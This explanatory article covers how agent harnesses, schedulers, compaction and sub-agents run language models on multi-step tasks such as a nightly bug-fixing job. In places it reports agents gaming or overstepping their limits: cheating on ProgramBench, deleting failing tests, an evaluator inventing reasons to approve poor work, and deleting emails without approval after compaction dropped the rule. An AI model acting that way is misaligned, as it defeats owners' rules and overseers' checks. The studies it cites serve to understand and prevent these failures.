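# Schedulers, sandboxes and generated prompts: how language models run multi-step work, and how people keep control of it

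## What is built around a language model so that it can carry out a task of many steps?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that acts on the model's output, for example by reading files, running programs or sending requests over a network, until a task is done. The model by itself only produces text. The software, called a *harness*, assembles each prompt, executes the actions specified in the model's output, stores the results and limits what those actions can touch. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are programming agents. Most people use them in a conversation, typing a request and watching the work. Engineers also run them on timers with nobody at the keyboard, and then the harness has to do much of what a person would otherwise do.

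### One call to a model

A program calls a model by sending it text, called the prompt, and gets text back. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) write this as a function, y = LM_m(c), where m identifies the model, c is the context (everything the program sends, which may include images) and y is the output. The model keeps no record of the prompt or its answer between calls. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the application sends the whole conversation again with each new message.

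The context also has a maximum size, the *context window*, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, gives 400,000 and one million tokens as examples of the limit, or about 300,000 and 750,000 words. A software project can be far larger. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product of about a million lines of code, which at ten tokens a line would be ten times the size of the larger window. Something therefore has to select what goes into the context, because whatever stays out "effectively doesn't exist" for the agent, as Lopopolo puts it.

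A long task needs memory that carries state from one call to the next and tools that act on the environment, and a bare model has neither (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*). The harness supplies memory by saving text and sending it to the model again. It supplies tools through the *tool call*. The prompt describes each available tool, and the model can then output a structured request such as `{"tool": "read_file", "path": "export/csv_writer.py"}` instead of an answer to the user. The harness recognises the format, reads the file and puts the contents into the next prompt, so the model itself executes nothing. Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, a programmer's account of learning to use these systems, writes that an agent must at least be able to read files, execute programs and make web requests.

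### The loop

Tool calls become useful when the harness runs them in a loop. Sun and colleagues divide this loop into six phases, which they find in broad outline in Claude Code, Codex and the open-source assistant OpenClaw.

0. *Initialise.* The harness sets up the standing instructions (the *system prompt*) and connects the tools.
1. *Build the context.* It puts together the current state of the conversation: instructions, task, earlier outputs, earlier results.
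2. *Call the model.* It sends that text and receives the output.
3. *Decide.* If the output contains a tool call, the harness goes on to execute it. If the output is a final answer, the loop ends.
4. *Collect the result.* The harness adds whatever the tool returned to the record.
5. *Check for overflow.* If the record has grown past a set threshold, the harness first condenses it (*compaction*). Then the cycle returns to phase 1.

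The harness calls the model in phase 2, and sometimes calls one in phase 5 to summarise older parts of the record. The rest is ordinary program code, which engineers can rewrite without retraining anything. In phase 3, the run ends only when the model's output takes the form of an answer, unless the harness also limits steps, time or money.

The record that the harness feeds back in this way is called a *session*. The model rereads it on every call, so most of what an agent reads is its own history. If the first prompt holds p tokens and each turn adds k more, the nth call reads p + (n − 1)k tokens, and N calls together read Np + kN(N − 1)/2, which grows with the square of the number of turns. With p = 10,000 and k = 2,000, the fiftieth call reads 108,000 tokens, and the fifty calls together read almost three million. Measured runs look similar. When Pan and colleagues ran one of their harnesses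 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, it averaged 41 model calls, 2.2 million tokens read and only 32,300 tokens written.

### A nightly bug-fixing job

Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) describes a *routine*, which consists of a prompt, a code repository and a set of connectors to outside services. The user configures it once, and Anthropic's servers then run it, even when the user's laptop is closed. One sample prompt, for a job that runs at two o'clock every night, is "pull the top bug from Linear, attempt a fix, and open a draft PR". Linear is an issue tracker, a shared list of bugs and requests. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change that other people can inspect before anyone merges it into the product, and "draft" marks it as unfinished.

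Suppose the top bug tonight is a customer's complaint that exported spreadsheets are missing their last row. The first three turns of the loop might go like this.

At two o'clock the timer starts a run. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the sentence about the top bug, and calls the model. The model outputs a tool call to fetch the highest-priority open bug from the tracker. The harness checks that the job is allowed to use this tool, sends the request and adds the tracker's reply, which includes the customer's own words, to the session. The session is still short, so the overflow check changes nothing.

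For the second turn, the harness sends all of that again with the complaint at the end. This time the model outputs a command that searches the repository for the word "export". The harness runs the command and adds the forty matching lines to the input.

One of the forty lines comes from a file named `csv_writer.py`. On the third turn, the output includes a request for that file, and the harness adds the file's three hundred lines to the prompt, which now contains the faulty code for the first time. Later turns would be for editing the file, running the tests, adding any failures to the prompt and opening the pull request.

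The second and third prompts are *generated prompts*, which software assembles or a model writes without anyone typing them. In this case, a stranger supplied part of the wording. Three other components do work that a person at the keyboard would otherwise do. The *scheduler* starts a run at a set time, after an interval or when an event occurs. The *sandbox* limits commands to certain files, network addresses and system functions. The *permissions* determine which actions the harness executes at once, which it holds until someone approves them and which it refuses. Holding an action for approval is of little use in an *unattended run* such as this one, at two in the morning, because nobody is there to answer.

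The scheduler is separate from the loop and contains no intelligence. Adding one lets the same agent run on a timer. For their benchmark, Sun and colleagues rewrote OpenClaw's loop in another programming language and left out everything that keeps a personal assistant running from day to day, including its timed prompts, links to messaging services and plugin system. The loop could still carry out single tasks, with a system prompt about 65% shorter.

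### Harness, scaffold, framework, orchestrator

Writers use several terms, often loosely, for the software around a model. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding harnesses in July 2026 for *Harness Engineering*, which draws the most careful distinctions available among these terms. They start from the formula agent = model + harness.

A *harness* is everything in the agent except the model. *Scaffold* means nearly the same thing. When Barbaste and colleagues distinguish the two, they use "scaffold" for the structural code (the loop and the lists of tools) and "harness" for the finished product that contains it, with its user interface and permission system. Other engineers use "scaffold" only for what the software assembles before the first call. Gertler and colleagues reject that division because a running harness keeps reassembling the same material,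 so they use "harness" for all of it.

A *framework*, such as LangChain or AutoGen, is a library that a developer uses to build an agent, while a harness is a program the developer works in. Barbaste and colleagues found no general-purpose agent framework in the running code of any of the eleven harnesses, whose makers had written the loops by hand.

An *orchestrator* coordinates one or more harnesses and has no editing loop of its own. Omnigent, which Databricks released in June 2026, manages eleven vendors' harnesses. An *evaluation harness* wraps a whole agent to run it against test tasks. This older term comes from software testing and is largely unrelated to the other sense of "harness".

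The harness and the model are less separate than the formula implies. Gertler and colleagues point out that companies train some models further with a particular harness, so the two can fit each other in ways that would be lost if either were replaced.

### Seven subsystems

Barbaste and colleagues divide the harness into seven subsystems. They find that all eleven systems they studied reflect a decision about each subsystem, even if only to leave it out. The smallest system is Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program from Princeton and Stanford. The last column of the table below applies the same division to the nightly job.

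| Subsystem | What it does | In Mini-SWE-Agent | In the nightly job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions; handles stopping and failure | One plain `while` loop | Repeats from the bug report to the pull request |
| Model integration | Assembles the prompt and speaks the provider's protocol | One call, one template | Sends each prompt and receives the output |
| Tools and actions | Define and execute what the agent can do | One tool, the command line | Tracker, file search, editing, tests, pull requests |
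| Memory and context | Ration the context window; keep knowledge between sessions | A list of messages that only grows | Keeps the complaint and the test results in view |
| Safety and permissions | Decide what runs, what needs approval and what is forbidden; isolate execution | A cost limit and a step limit | Could allow a draft and refuse a merge |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates further agents | None | Could hand the code search to a *sub-agent*, a second model run with its own context window |
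| Extensibility | Lets users add capabilities | A convention for swapping parts | The connector to the tracker |

The core of Mini-SWE-Agent is about 100 lines of Python, and its whole source tree is about 5,000 lines. Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Barbaste and colleagues nevertheless place Mini-SWE-Agent's reported results on SWE-bench Verified in the same range as those of far larger systems. The developers of each system reported their own results, using different models at different times, so the results are not a basis for ranking the systems, but they do suggest that a working loop needs little code.

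Most of the bulk serves other purposes. About three-fifths of the code in OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, belongs to its terminal, web and desktop clients and its developer kit, and much of what the large harnesses add elsewhere concerns safety, recovery from errors, cost and the user's convenience. (For Claude Code, the study relied on a copy of the source that had circulated since March 2026, and the product that Anthropic ships may differ.)

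Dividing the system into seven components is a matter of choice. Gertler and colleagues count eight, and the most useful difference is that they treat the sandbox and permissions as separate, because either can fail while the other works. In the nightly job, a command might delete the test that exposes the bug, which would let the change pass. The permissions would have failed, but the sandbox would be intact because the test file is inside the area where the job may work. Conversely, approval rules can't restrain a process that has escaped its sandbox. If a vendor reports a single "security layer", the buyer can't tell which of these failures to expect.

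### From ReAct to "harness engineering"

All eleven systems in the study run variations of a pattern described in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step t, the agent's context is the whole record so far, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), where each o is an observation and each a an action. *ReAct*'s new idea was to add all texts to the set of possible actions. A step could then also be a written "thought", which changes nothing outside the record but is available to later steps.

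The ReAct paper tested its method on PaLM-540B, a Google model, using a few worked examples. Results were mixed on questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia. ReAct got 60.9% right on the fact-checking set FEVER, compared with 56.3% for written reasoning without actions, but on the question set HotpotQA it got 27.4%, compared with 29.4% for reasoning alone. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct beat earlier systems trained on many examples by 34 percentage points.

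*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. It reports that on ALFWorld several GPT models did better when the examples did not interleave reasoning with action, and that replacing the thoughts with weaker or even irrelevant guidance left results the same or improved them. If that is right, the thoughts between actions did not cause the gain. These findings do not count against the cycle of action, result and new prompt, which today's harnesses have kept.

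Yao and colleagues also found that the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, a failure that became notorious a few months later. In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a name, a role and up to five goals, and the program broke these into subtasks and worked through them with web and file tools. It became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also made things up, got stuck repeating itself and was expensive to run. At three cents per thousand tokens read, fifty calls of 8,000 tokens each cost $12 before any output.

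*Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) attributes the repetition to the way AutoGPT chained thoughts together, with nothing to detect that the run had stalled or strayed from its task, and proposes adding a supervising agent. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the finite context window, and some developers likewise thought the program had lost track of what it had already done. Forgetting is probably only part of the cause, because in Yao and colleagues' experiments the model repeated earlier steps even though they were still in the prompt.

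The name for work on these problems, "harness engineering", is recent. On 5 February 2026 Hashimoto wrote that he had started using it for his habit of building something, whenever an agent makes a mistake, to prevent the same mistake in future. He either adds a line to the instruction file that the agent reads at the start or writes a small program that the agent can use to check its work. Six days later OpenAI published Lopopolo's article with the phrase as its title. According to *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, the word "harness" occurs only once in the body of that article, and the title may have been an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto's post. The one occurrence is in the phrase "evaluation harnesses", where the word has its other sense. By July Barbaste and colleagues were using the term much more broadly than Hashimoto had, for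 the design of the entire layer.

Lopopolo sums up his team's way of working as "Humans steer. Agents execute." This roughly describes *semi-autonomous* work, in which a person sets the goal and the limits and the software chooses the steps. How much is left to people varies widely. Given a single prompt from Lopopolo's engineers, the agent can reproduce a reported bug, fix it, open a pull request, respond to comments and merge the change without requiring human review. Lopopolo works for OpenAI and is describing its product, and he warns that the behaviour depends heavily on how his team arranged its code and tools. The nightly job leaves more to people. Its owner has fixed the hour, the repository, the connected services and the order of the work (bug, then fix, then draft). The software decides during the night which files to open, what to change and when to give up, and a person later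 decides whether the drafted change goes into the product.

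## Who writes the prompts when no person is typing?

The owner of the nightly job typed one instruction when setting it up. Since then, software has assembled every prompt from pieces written by several authors. Suppose the owner had added a second sentence, "Leave the `billing` folder alone, because another team is rewriting it." Whether that sentence still has any effect late in the run depends on how the harness builds its prompts.

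### The parts of one prompt

The table below shows what the model might read on its forty-first call of the night. The token counts are illustrative.

| Part | In the nightly job | Who wrote it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| System text | General instructions for a coding agent | The companies behind the model and the harness | 3,000 |
| Tool descriptions | How to run a command, edit a file or query the tracker | The harness's developers and, for the tracker, whoever built the connector | 3,500 |
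| Project instruction file | "Run the tests before opening a pull request" | The owner's team | 1,000 |
| Stored memory | "The export tests take four minutes" | The model, on an earlier night | 400 |
| Environment note | The current folder and command shell | The harness | 60 |
| Goal | Top bug, fix, draft; leave `billing` alone | The owner | 40 |
| Thirty-nine earlier steps | Commands, file contents, the customer's complaint | The model (commands) and outside sources (results) | 58,500 |
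| Latest step | A test run and its output | The model (command) and the test program (output) | 1,500 |

The total is 68,000 tokens, and the owner's instruction accounts for about one in every 1,700.

A model is supposed to give some of these parts more weight than others. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's harness marks the difference. Codex sends the server a list of items, and each item in the opening prompt has a *role*. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own messages). Codex writes a developer message that describes the sandbox and the rules for asking permission. It then adds the contents of the instruction files, the environment note and finally the person's request, all under the role "user". That role therefore covers text that a program wrote as well as text that a person typed.

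Harnesses differ in where they put the same material. In the general design that Sun and colleagues describe, the system prompt has slots for the agent's identity, its memory, guidance on tools, facts about the machine, rules of behaviour and *skills* (instructions for particular kinds of work). Files such as `AGENTS.md` typically fill these slots. The same sentence in the same file can therefore reach the model with more or less authority, depending on which product loads it.

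### Why a long run outgrows its prompt

If every prompt contains 8,000 fixed tokens and each step adds 1,500 to the next prompt, the model reads about 8.2 million tokens over a hundred calls, although the last prompt is only 156,500 tokens long.

Providers can avoid most of the repeated computation through *prompt caching*. Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse its earlier work on the shared part. Bolin writes that the computation needed to run the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of with its square. A single difference near the beginning of the prompt prevents most of this reuse, as happened when Codex listed some outside tools in an inconsistent order. To keep the earlier text unchanged, if someone changes the permissions halfway through a session, Codex leaves the old permission message in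 place and adds a new one at the end, so the model reads both.

Caching lowers the cost of a long prompt but doesn't shorten it. If the limit is 160,000 tokens, the record reaches 159,500 after 101 steps, and the next step exceeds the limit. A window of a million tokens would last about 661 steps, which a job that runs for many hours can also use up. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026), a software engineer's survey of current practice, reports that models get steadily worse as the window fills, so performance drops before the limit is reached. To continue the job, the harness has to remove part of the record.

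### What a summary leaves out

When the record of a task nears the model's context limit, the harness usually replaces it with a shorter version, a step called *compaction*. The threshold is often between 90% and 95% of the limit. The *compactor*, which produces the shorter version, is most often the same model that is doing the work, and the harness prompts it to summarise its progress.

In the design that Sun and colleagues describe, the harness first clears old tool results, then has a model condense older stretches of the conversation, and cuts text outright only to stay within the hard limit. Codex now uses a service on OpenAI's servers that returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one. Bolin says the encrypted item preserves the model's understanding of the conversation, but a person cannot read it to check.

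Suppose the nightly job has reached its limit, and the model writes this summary:

> The task is to fix the top bug in Linear (exported spreadsheets lose their last row) and open a draft PR. `csv_writer.py` gets its row count from `billing/row_count.py`, which returns a count that is one too low. The last-row test fails. The next steps are to correct the row count, run the tests and open the draft PR.

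The summary is accurate and would help a programmer taking over the job, but it leaves out the rule about the `billing` folder, and the next step is to edit a file in that folder. OpenCode, the open-source harness, starts the new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The owner's own words are no longer in the prompt either, so the model can't read the rule and breaks it by editing the file.

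The summary did keep the word "draft", which describes the thing to be delivered. Summaries of real sessions show the same bias toward what is to be delivered. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used a model to extract 269 user instructions from 44 recorded coding sessions with agents, then checked which ones appeared in the next summary. About 19% were missing, or 24.5% when a different model did the judging. Only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build were missing, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The paper suggests this is probably because a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue. A lost feature requirement may also be recoverable from the half-finished code on disk, while a prohibition that the agent has so far respected leaves no trace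 in the files.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary is based on the one before. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on ProgramBench, a test in which an agent must rebuild an existing program without copying it, going online or wrapping the original. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have caused it.

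Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what an agent does when compaction drops a rule. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a scripted message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30. These violations occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, reports similar results from 1,323 runs with seven models, with a violation rate of 38% when the rule was missing and no violations when it survived.

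The two larger studies differ on how often rules disappear. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, only 17% of the constraints survived, whereas Salle and colleagues found that 81% did. Differences between the tests explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models as compactors. They placed each constraint once, at the top of a context of about 100,000 tokens, and built many of those contexts by joining separate conversations. They also left feature requirements out of their count, and those are the easiest instructions to keep. Salle and colleagues' sessions are more like the nightly job, and on their figures the `billing` rule would have about a one-in-three chance of disappearing at the first compaction. This estimate is rough because it comes from 44 sessions in which people were present and could repeat themselves.

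Storing the rules separately from the summary works better than asking for a more careful summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any standing constraint into a list S, which the harness attached to C(H) before continuing. More than 90% of the constraints survived, and the share of test questions on which the model complied rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Chen kept the text of the rule itself in the prompt, which took about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero. An owner whose harness works like OpenCode can get part of the benefit by putting the rule in the system prompt, which the harness restores after each compaction. However, an agent can still break a rule that is in its prompt. When Wang and colleagues restated their rule immediately after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 out of 100 sessions.

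### Notes for the next session

The harness can instead end the session and start a new one, carrying over only files. Anthropic calls this a *context reset*. The company began using resets because some models wrapped up their work early as they approached what they treated as the end of the context window. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did this after compaction, because it was continuing the same long job, but not in a fresh session with a good handover file. Resets used more tokens, added delay and made the harness more complex. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not wrap up early, and Anthropic's later harness for long builds went back to compaction.

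Notes are also the only way to carry anything from one night to the next. Osmani describes an earlier Anthropic harness in which each session works on a single feature, runs the tests, saves the code and adds an entry to `claude-progress.txt` for the next session. People can read and correct such a file, unlike an encrypted summary.

The next session has little but the file to go on, so it works from a mistake in a note as if it were true. If the model writes on Monday night that the last-row test is unreliable and its failures can be ignored, Tuesday's session reads this as established fact, without seeing the half-hour of failed attempts that led to it. Osmani warns of a similar problem with long-term memory, where an agent picks up a shortcut from a few unusual cases and then applies it everywhere. He also describes how goals become less accurate as an agent repeatedly summarises them.

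### Task lists

Some notes concern what to do next. In the spring of 2023 Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released BabyAGI, a short Python program built around a queue of tasks. The user supplied an objective and a first task. One model call carried out the task at the front of the queue, a second used the result to propose new tasks, and a third reordered the queue. The program then repeated these steps with the next task. From the second round on, a model had written nearly every task.

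The queue let the program work toward an objective over more than one call, using very few extra tokens. The objective stayed unchanged in the prompts, but the tasks could drift far from it because a model generated each one in response to the result of the last. No step checked whether the objective had been met.

Later harnesses fix the list at the start. In the Anthropic system that Osmani describes, an *initializer* agent runs once, expands the user's request into a structured file of features and writes a setup script. Every later session picks its work from that file. Osmani thinks the most useful single precaution in long runs is to write down testable conditions for "done" before work begins, because the agent then can't redefine the goal halfway. An agent can still cheat, for example by deleting a failing test, and the Anthropic prompt forbids removing or editing tests.

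A model that expands a request also adds requirements the user never asked for. Some of these additions are intended, because a one-line request leaves almost everything unspecified. But once they are in the file, no one can tell them apart from the user's own requirements unless the harness records which ones the model added.

### Code that sets the order, and models that choose it

A developer can avoid much of this by writing the sequence of prompts in advance. In a *fixed chain*, ordinary code decides which call comes next and the model only fills in the content. For the nightly job, a script could fetch the top bug, ask the model which files are relevant, ask for a corrected version of those files, run the tests and open a draft. Agentless, one of the systems that Barbaste and colleagues discuss, works roughly this way, finding the fault, repairing it and validating the repair, in that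 order. Its reported results are competitive with those of agents that choose their own steps.

The developer of a chain knows which text will reach which call. The script could paste the `billing` rule into every prompt, so the model would read the owner's rule directly and not a summary of it. But a chain works badly when something unexpected happens. If the fault is in `billing/row_count.py`, a script with no step for "the cause is somewhere we may not touch" will probably produce a poor patch to `csv_writer.py`. In a loop, the model could read the file, recognise the conflict and write a comment for the other team, if the rule is still in its context.

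Pan and colleagues wrote the stages, roles and stopping conditions of several harnesses as plain-language documents, which a model interpreted as it ran the job. Exact operations, such as running tests, remained in code. One harness shrank from about 60,000 tokens of program material to a 2,900-token document, short enough for a person to read through. They advise writing clauses with an observable result, such as running the verifier only after there is a candidate patch, because "be careful" gives the model nothing definite to do.

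Their agents followed these documents more loosely than a computer follows code. In tests on desktop software, an agent given a document describing a series of screen actions sometimes skipped those actions and got the result with a shell command or by editing a file. Pan and colleagues regard this flexibility as a benefit, and it often does help agents complete tasks. An owner who also cares how the agent gets the result would need to put that part of the policy in code.

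### Planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's 2026 harness for building whole applications combines these techniques. Agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it even when it is plainly mediocre, so the harness splits the work among three agents, each with its own prompt.

The *planner* expands one to four sentences from a person into a product specification. The engineer told it to be ambitious about scope and to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those would spread to everything built on them. The planner turned a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games into sixteen features spread over ten *sprints*, or blocks of work. One feature was an AI-assisted level designer, since the engineer had also asked the planner to look for places to add AI.

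The *generator* writes the code. Before each sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the *evaluator* reviews the proposal. The two exchange files until they agree on the terms, which become the *sprint contract*. The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria. The generator then does the work, and the evaluator tests the finished program through a browser, clicking as a user would and checking the database behind it. It grades the sprint on several measures, each with a minimum grade. If any grade is below its minimum, the sprint fails, and the evaluator's criticism goes into the generator's next prompt.

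In this arrangement, the person who wants the program writes one sentence. The engineer who writes the standing prompts has much more influence, though it is less visible. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults but then generated reasons to approve the work anyway, so the engineer repeatedly checked the logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt. Small choices of wording also had unintended effects. In a related experiment with web pages, the phrase "museum quality" in the grading criteria pushed the designs towards one particular look.

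The engineer compared the harness with a single agent given the same one-sentence prompt about retro games. Only the harness produced a game that responded to the controls, and its run cost more than twenty times as much. Each was run only once on this task, so the comparison shows that the design can work but not how much each part contributes.

Some parts of the harness soon became unnecessary. The engineer first cut it back drastically, but could not match the earlier results or tell which cut had caused the problem. Removing one component at a time worked better, and Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 during this work gave a further reason to simplify. The engineer removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build, but kept the planner because without it the generator started coding at once and built less. The evaluator still found faults in a music editor produced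 by a four-hour run that cost $124: users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button did not record anything. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth paying for when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone, a limit that changes with each new model.

### When a model's choice looks like a person's order

Many harnesses also let the model create sub-agents while it works. Sun and colleagues list a general sub-agent with every tool and an "explore" sub-agent that can only read. Each has its own context window and returns a summary. If the nightly job sends a sub-agent to search the code, and the sub-agent reads 60,000 tokens and returns a 500-token summary, the main session grows by only those 500 tokens plus a short instruction. This saves about as much space as forty steps would use. Several sub-agents can also search at the same time.

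The sub-agent knows only what the first agent passes on. Pan and colleagues call this a *task packet* and keep it narrow. If the packet contains only "correct the row count in `row_count.py` and make the last-row test pass", the sub-agent never receives the rule about `billing`, even though no compaction has taken place. The sub-agent's report back can also leave out a doubt or a failed attempt. Pan and colleagues list information loss at these handoffs among the things still to improve in their system.

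The makers of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, divided the work even more strictly. According to Osmani, they first used agents of equal rank that shared files and locked them while writing, but the agents became cautious and kept working without finishing anything. Loosening the rules for sharing files did not solve the problem. The company now uses *planners* that study the code and issue tasks, *workers* that carry out the tasks without coordinating or considering the larger aim, and *judges* that decide when a round is complete. Such a worker cannot notice that its task conflicts with something the customer said.

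Delegation can also give a model's guess the authority of a user's instruction. In the first agent's own session, its idea appears as the model's output, under the assistant role, which has the lowest priority of the four roles in Codex's scheme. In Pan and colleagues' system, the first agent delegates by using the command line to start another copy of itself with the packet as its task. A program started this way ordinarily can't detect whether a person or another program typed the command. The packet arrives where a person's request would be, so the new agent has good reason to treat it as one.

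Suppose the first agent in the nightly job comes to believe that the last-row test is out of date. It tells a sub-agent: "Delete the obsolete last-row test." The owner never said that the test was obsolete and might have refused to have it deleted. Nothing in the sub-agent's context gives it grounds to ask, because there the deletion is the assignment. If the sub-agent then reports "test removed as requested", the first agent's record contains what looks like confirmation that somebody wanted this. Neither agent needs to have misbehaved for the result to be wrong. (The same gap gives outsiders an opening, if they can get their own text into the first agent's context.)

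The same confusion can affect the remedy for compaction. Wang and colleagues' small model searches the user's messages for constraints. If the harness also labels its own notices and another agent's packets as "user", the small model could copy a model's decision into the permanent list, alongside the owner's rules.

Harness developers can reduce the problem by recording the source of each instruction and copying the owner's original words into every packet, which would add forty tokens for the nightly job. They can also limit a sub-agent's powers in code, as with the read-only "explore" type, so that a mistaken order to delete something will fail no matter who appears to have given it. If a sub-agent needs to change files, some other check has to compare the action with what the owner asked for. None of the four roles that Bolin lists is reserved for instructions from another agent, so they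 do not make that comparison easier.

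## What decides when the model runs again, and when it stops?

After a run of the loop ends, the scheduler uses a rule to start the next one. The rule can be a clock time, a fixed interval, an interval the model chooses, an outside event, or a goal that a second model checks each time the first model finishes. Anthropic calls everything from one prompt to the model's final answer a *turn*, so a single turn can take dozens of passes through the loop.

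### Five triggers

The nightly job starts at a clock time. Most schedulers write such times in the notation of cron, the standard Unix timer, where `0 2 * * *` means minute 0 of hour 2 on every day of every month. The expression `0 9 15 * 1` runs at nine o'clock on every 15th and also on every Monday, but it is easy to misread as running only when the 15th is a Monday. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* puts the actual frequency at five or six times a month. Time zones cause similar mistakes. Anthropic's scheduler for open sessions reads cron times in the user's time zone, but its cloud service reads times with no specified time zone as UTC. For an owner in New York, the cloud service would start the two o'clock job at nine or ten in the evening.

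A fixed interval suits *polling*, where the agent repeatedly checks whether something has changed. In Claude Code, typing `/loop 20m` and a prompt repeats that prompt every twenty minutes. The harness converts the interval to a cron expression. Cron can't repeat a job evenly every 7 or 90 minutes, so the harness rounds such intervals to the nearest one that cron can. Each check requires at least one model call, even if nothing has changed.

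If the user leaves out the interval, the model chooses a delay after each turn, from one minute to one hour. It picks a short delay if a build is about to finish and a long one if nothing is pending, and Claude Code prints the delay and the reason. OpenClaw has a similar feature, but the owner sets the shortest and longest delay, and the harness silently adjusts any delay the model proposes outside that range. If the run fails, the harness discards the proposed delay, because failed runs follow a separate retry schedule.

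An event trigger starts the agent when something happens, so the agent doesn't have to keep checking. A new pull request on GitHub or a web request from a monitoring tool can start one of Anthropic's cloud jobs. Each event starts its own session, so two quick updates to one pull request produce two sessions with no information about each other. Anthropic also drops any GitHub events above an hourly limit. A timed job is less vulnerable to this kind of loss, because if the nightly job misses a run, the bug is still in the tracker the next night.

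OpenClaw also combines schedules with events. A *condition watcher* is a short script that runs on a schedule, no more often than every 30 seconds, and compares its result with the previous one. The harness calls the model only if the script reports a change, so checks that find no change use no tokens. OpenClaw advises owners to make the script report its own failures too, because a broken watcher otherwise looks like one with nothing to report.

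With a goal condition, the next turn can start as soon as the last one ends. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the `/goal` command, which takes a condition such as "all tests in `test/auth` pass". After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible" with a short reason. If the condition is not yet met, Claude Code passes the reason to the main model as guidance for its next turn, so the small model also writes part of the prompt. The goal ends when the small model returns "met" or "impossible".

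Unlike the evaluator in Anthropic's application-building harness, which clicked through the finished program, this evaluator has no tools and can judge only what the main model has already shown in the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a test command finishing without an error. It also recommends stating anything that must not change along the way.

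### Claude Code's session scheduler

According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, the scheduler inside an open Claude Code session checks every second for due tasks and queues their prompts at low priority. A queued prompt waits until the current turn ends. Anthropic doesn't explain this rule, but a prompt that arrived mid-turn could distract the model from a half-finished edit. If a task comes due several times while the model is busy, its prompt runs only once, when the session becomes idle. The scheduler doesn't make up runs that came due while the session was closed.

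Claude Code deliberately starts each recurring task late, by up to half the gap between runs but never by more than thirty minutes. If everyone's nine o'clock task started at nine, many sessions would call Anthropic's servers at the same moment. An evenly spaced task is late by the same amount every time. Tasks that run every five minutes are an exception because of prompt caching. A run exactly five minutes after the last one would just miss a five-minute cache, so the scheduler starts each run fifteen seconds sooner.

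A session can hold up to 50 scheduled tasks, and Anthropic gives no reason for this limit. Recurring tasks expire seven days after the user creates them, after one final run. The expiry is meant to limit how long a forgotten loop can continue, but a loop that runs every ten minutes could still run about a thousand times in a week.

In a loop where the model sets the pace, the model might end a turn without choosing a delay or stopping the loop. Claude Code then schedules a single wake-up about twenty minutes later. If the model again does neither, the loop ends.

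This scheduler would suit the nightly job poorly. The job would run only on nights when the owner left Claude Code open, and it would expire after a week. It could also start any time between 2:00 and 2:30, though that would be harmless.

### Jobs that run without an open session

Anthropic now calls its routines *cloud scheduled tasks*. At the start of each run, a server copies the repository and opens a new session. Anthropic also offers desktop tasks, which start a new session on the user's machine and can use local files.

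| | `/loop` | Desktop task | Cloud task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to be on | Claude Code | The desktop app, on a computer that is awake | Nothing of the user's |
| What each run can remember | The conversation so far | Only what is in files or connected services | Only what is in files or connected services |
| Most frequent schedule | Every minute | Hourly in the form, more often if the user asks Claude to set it | Hourly |
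| After missed runs | One late run if the session was busy, none if it was closed | One catch-up run | Skips runs while GitHub is disconnected |
| Expiry | Seven days | No seven-day limit | No seven-day limit |

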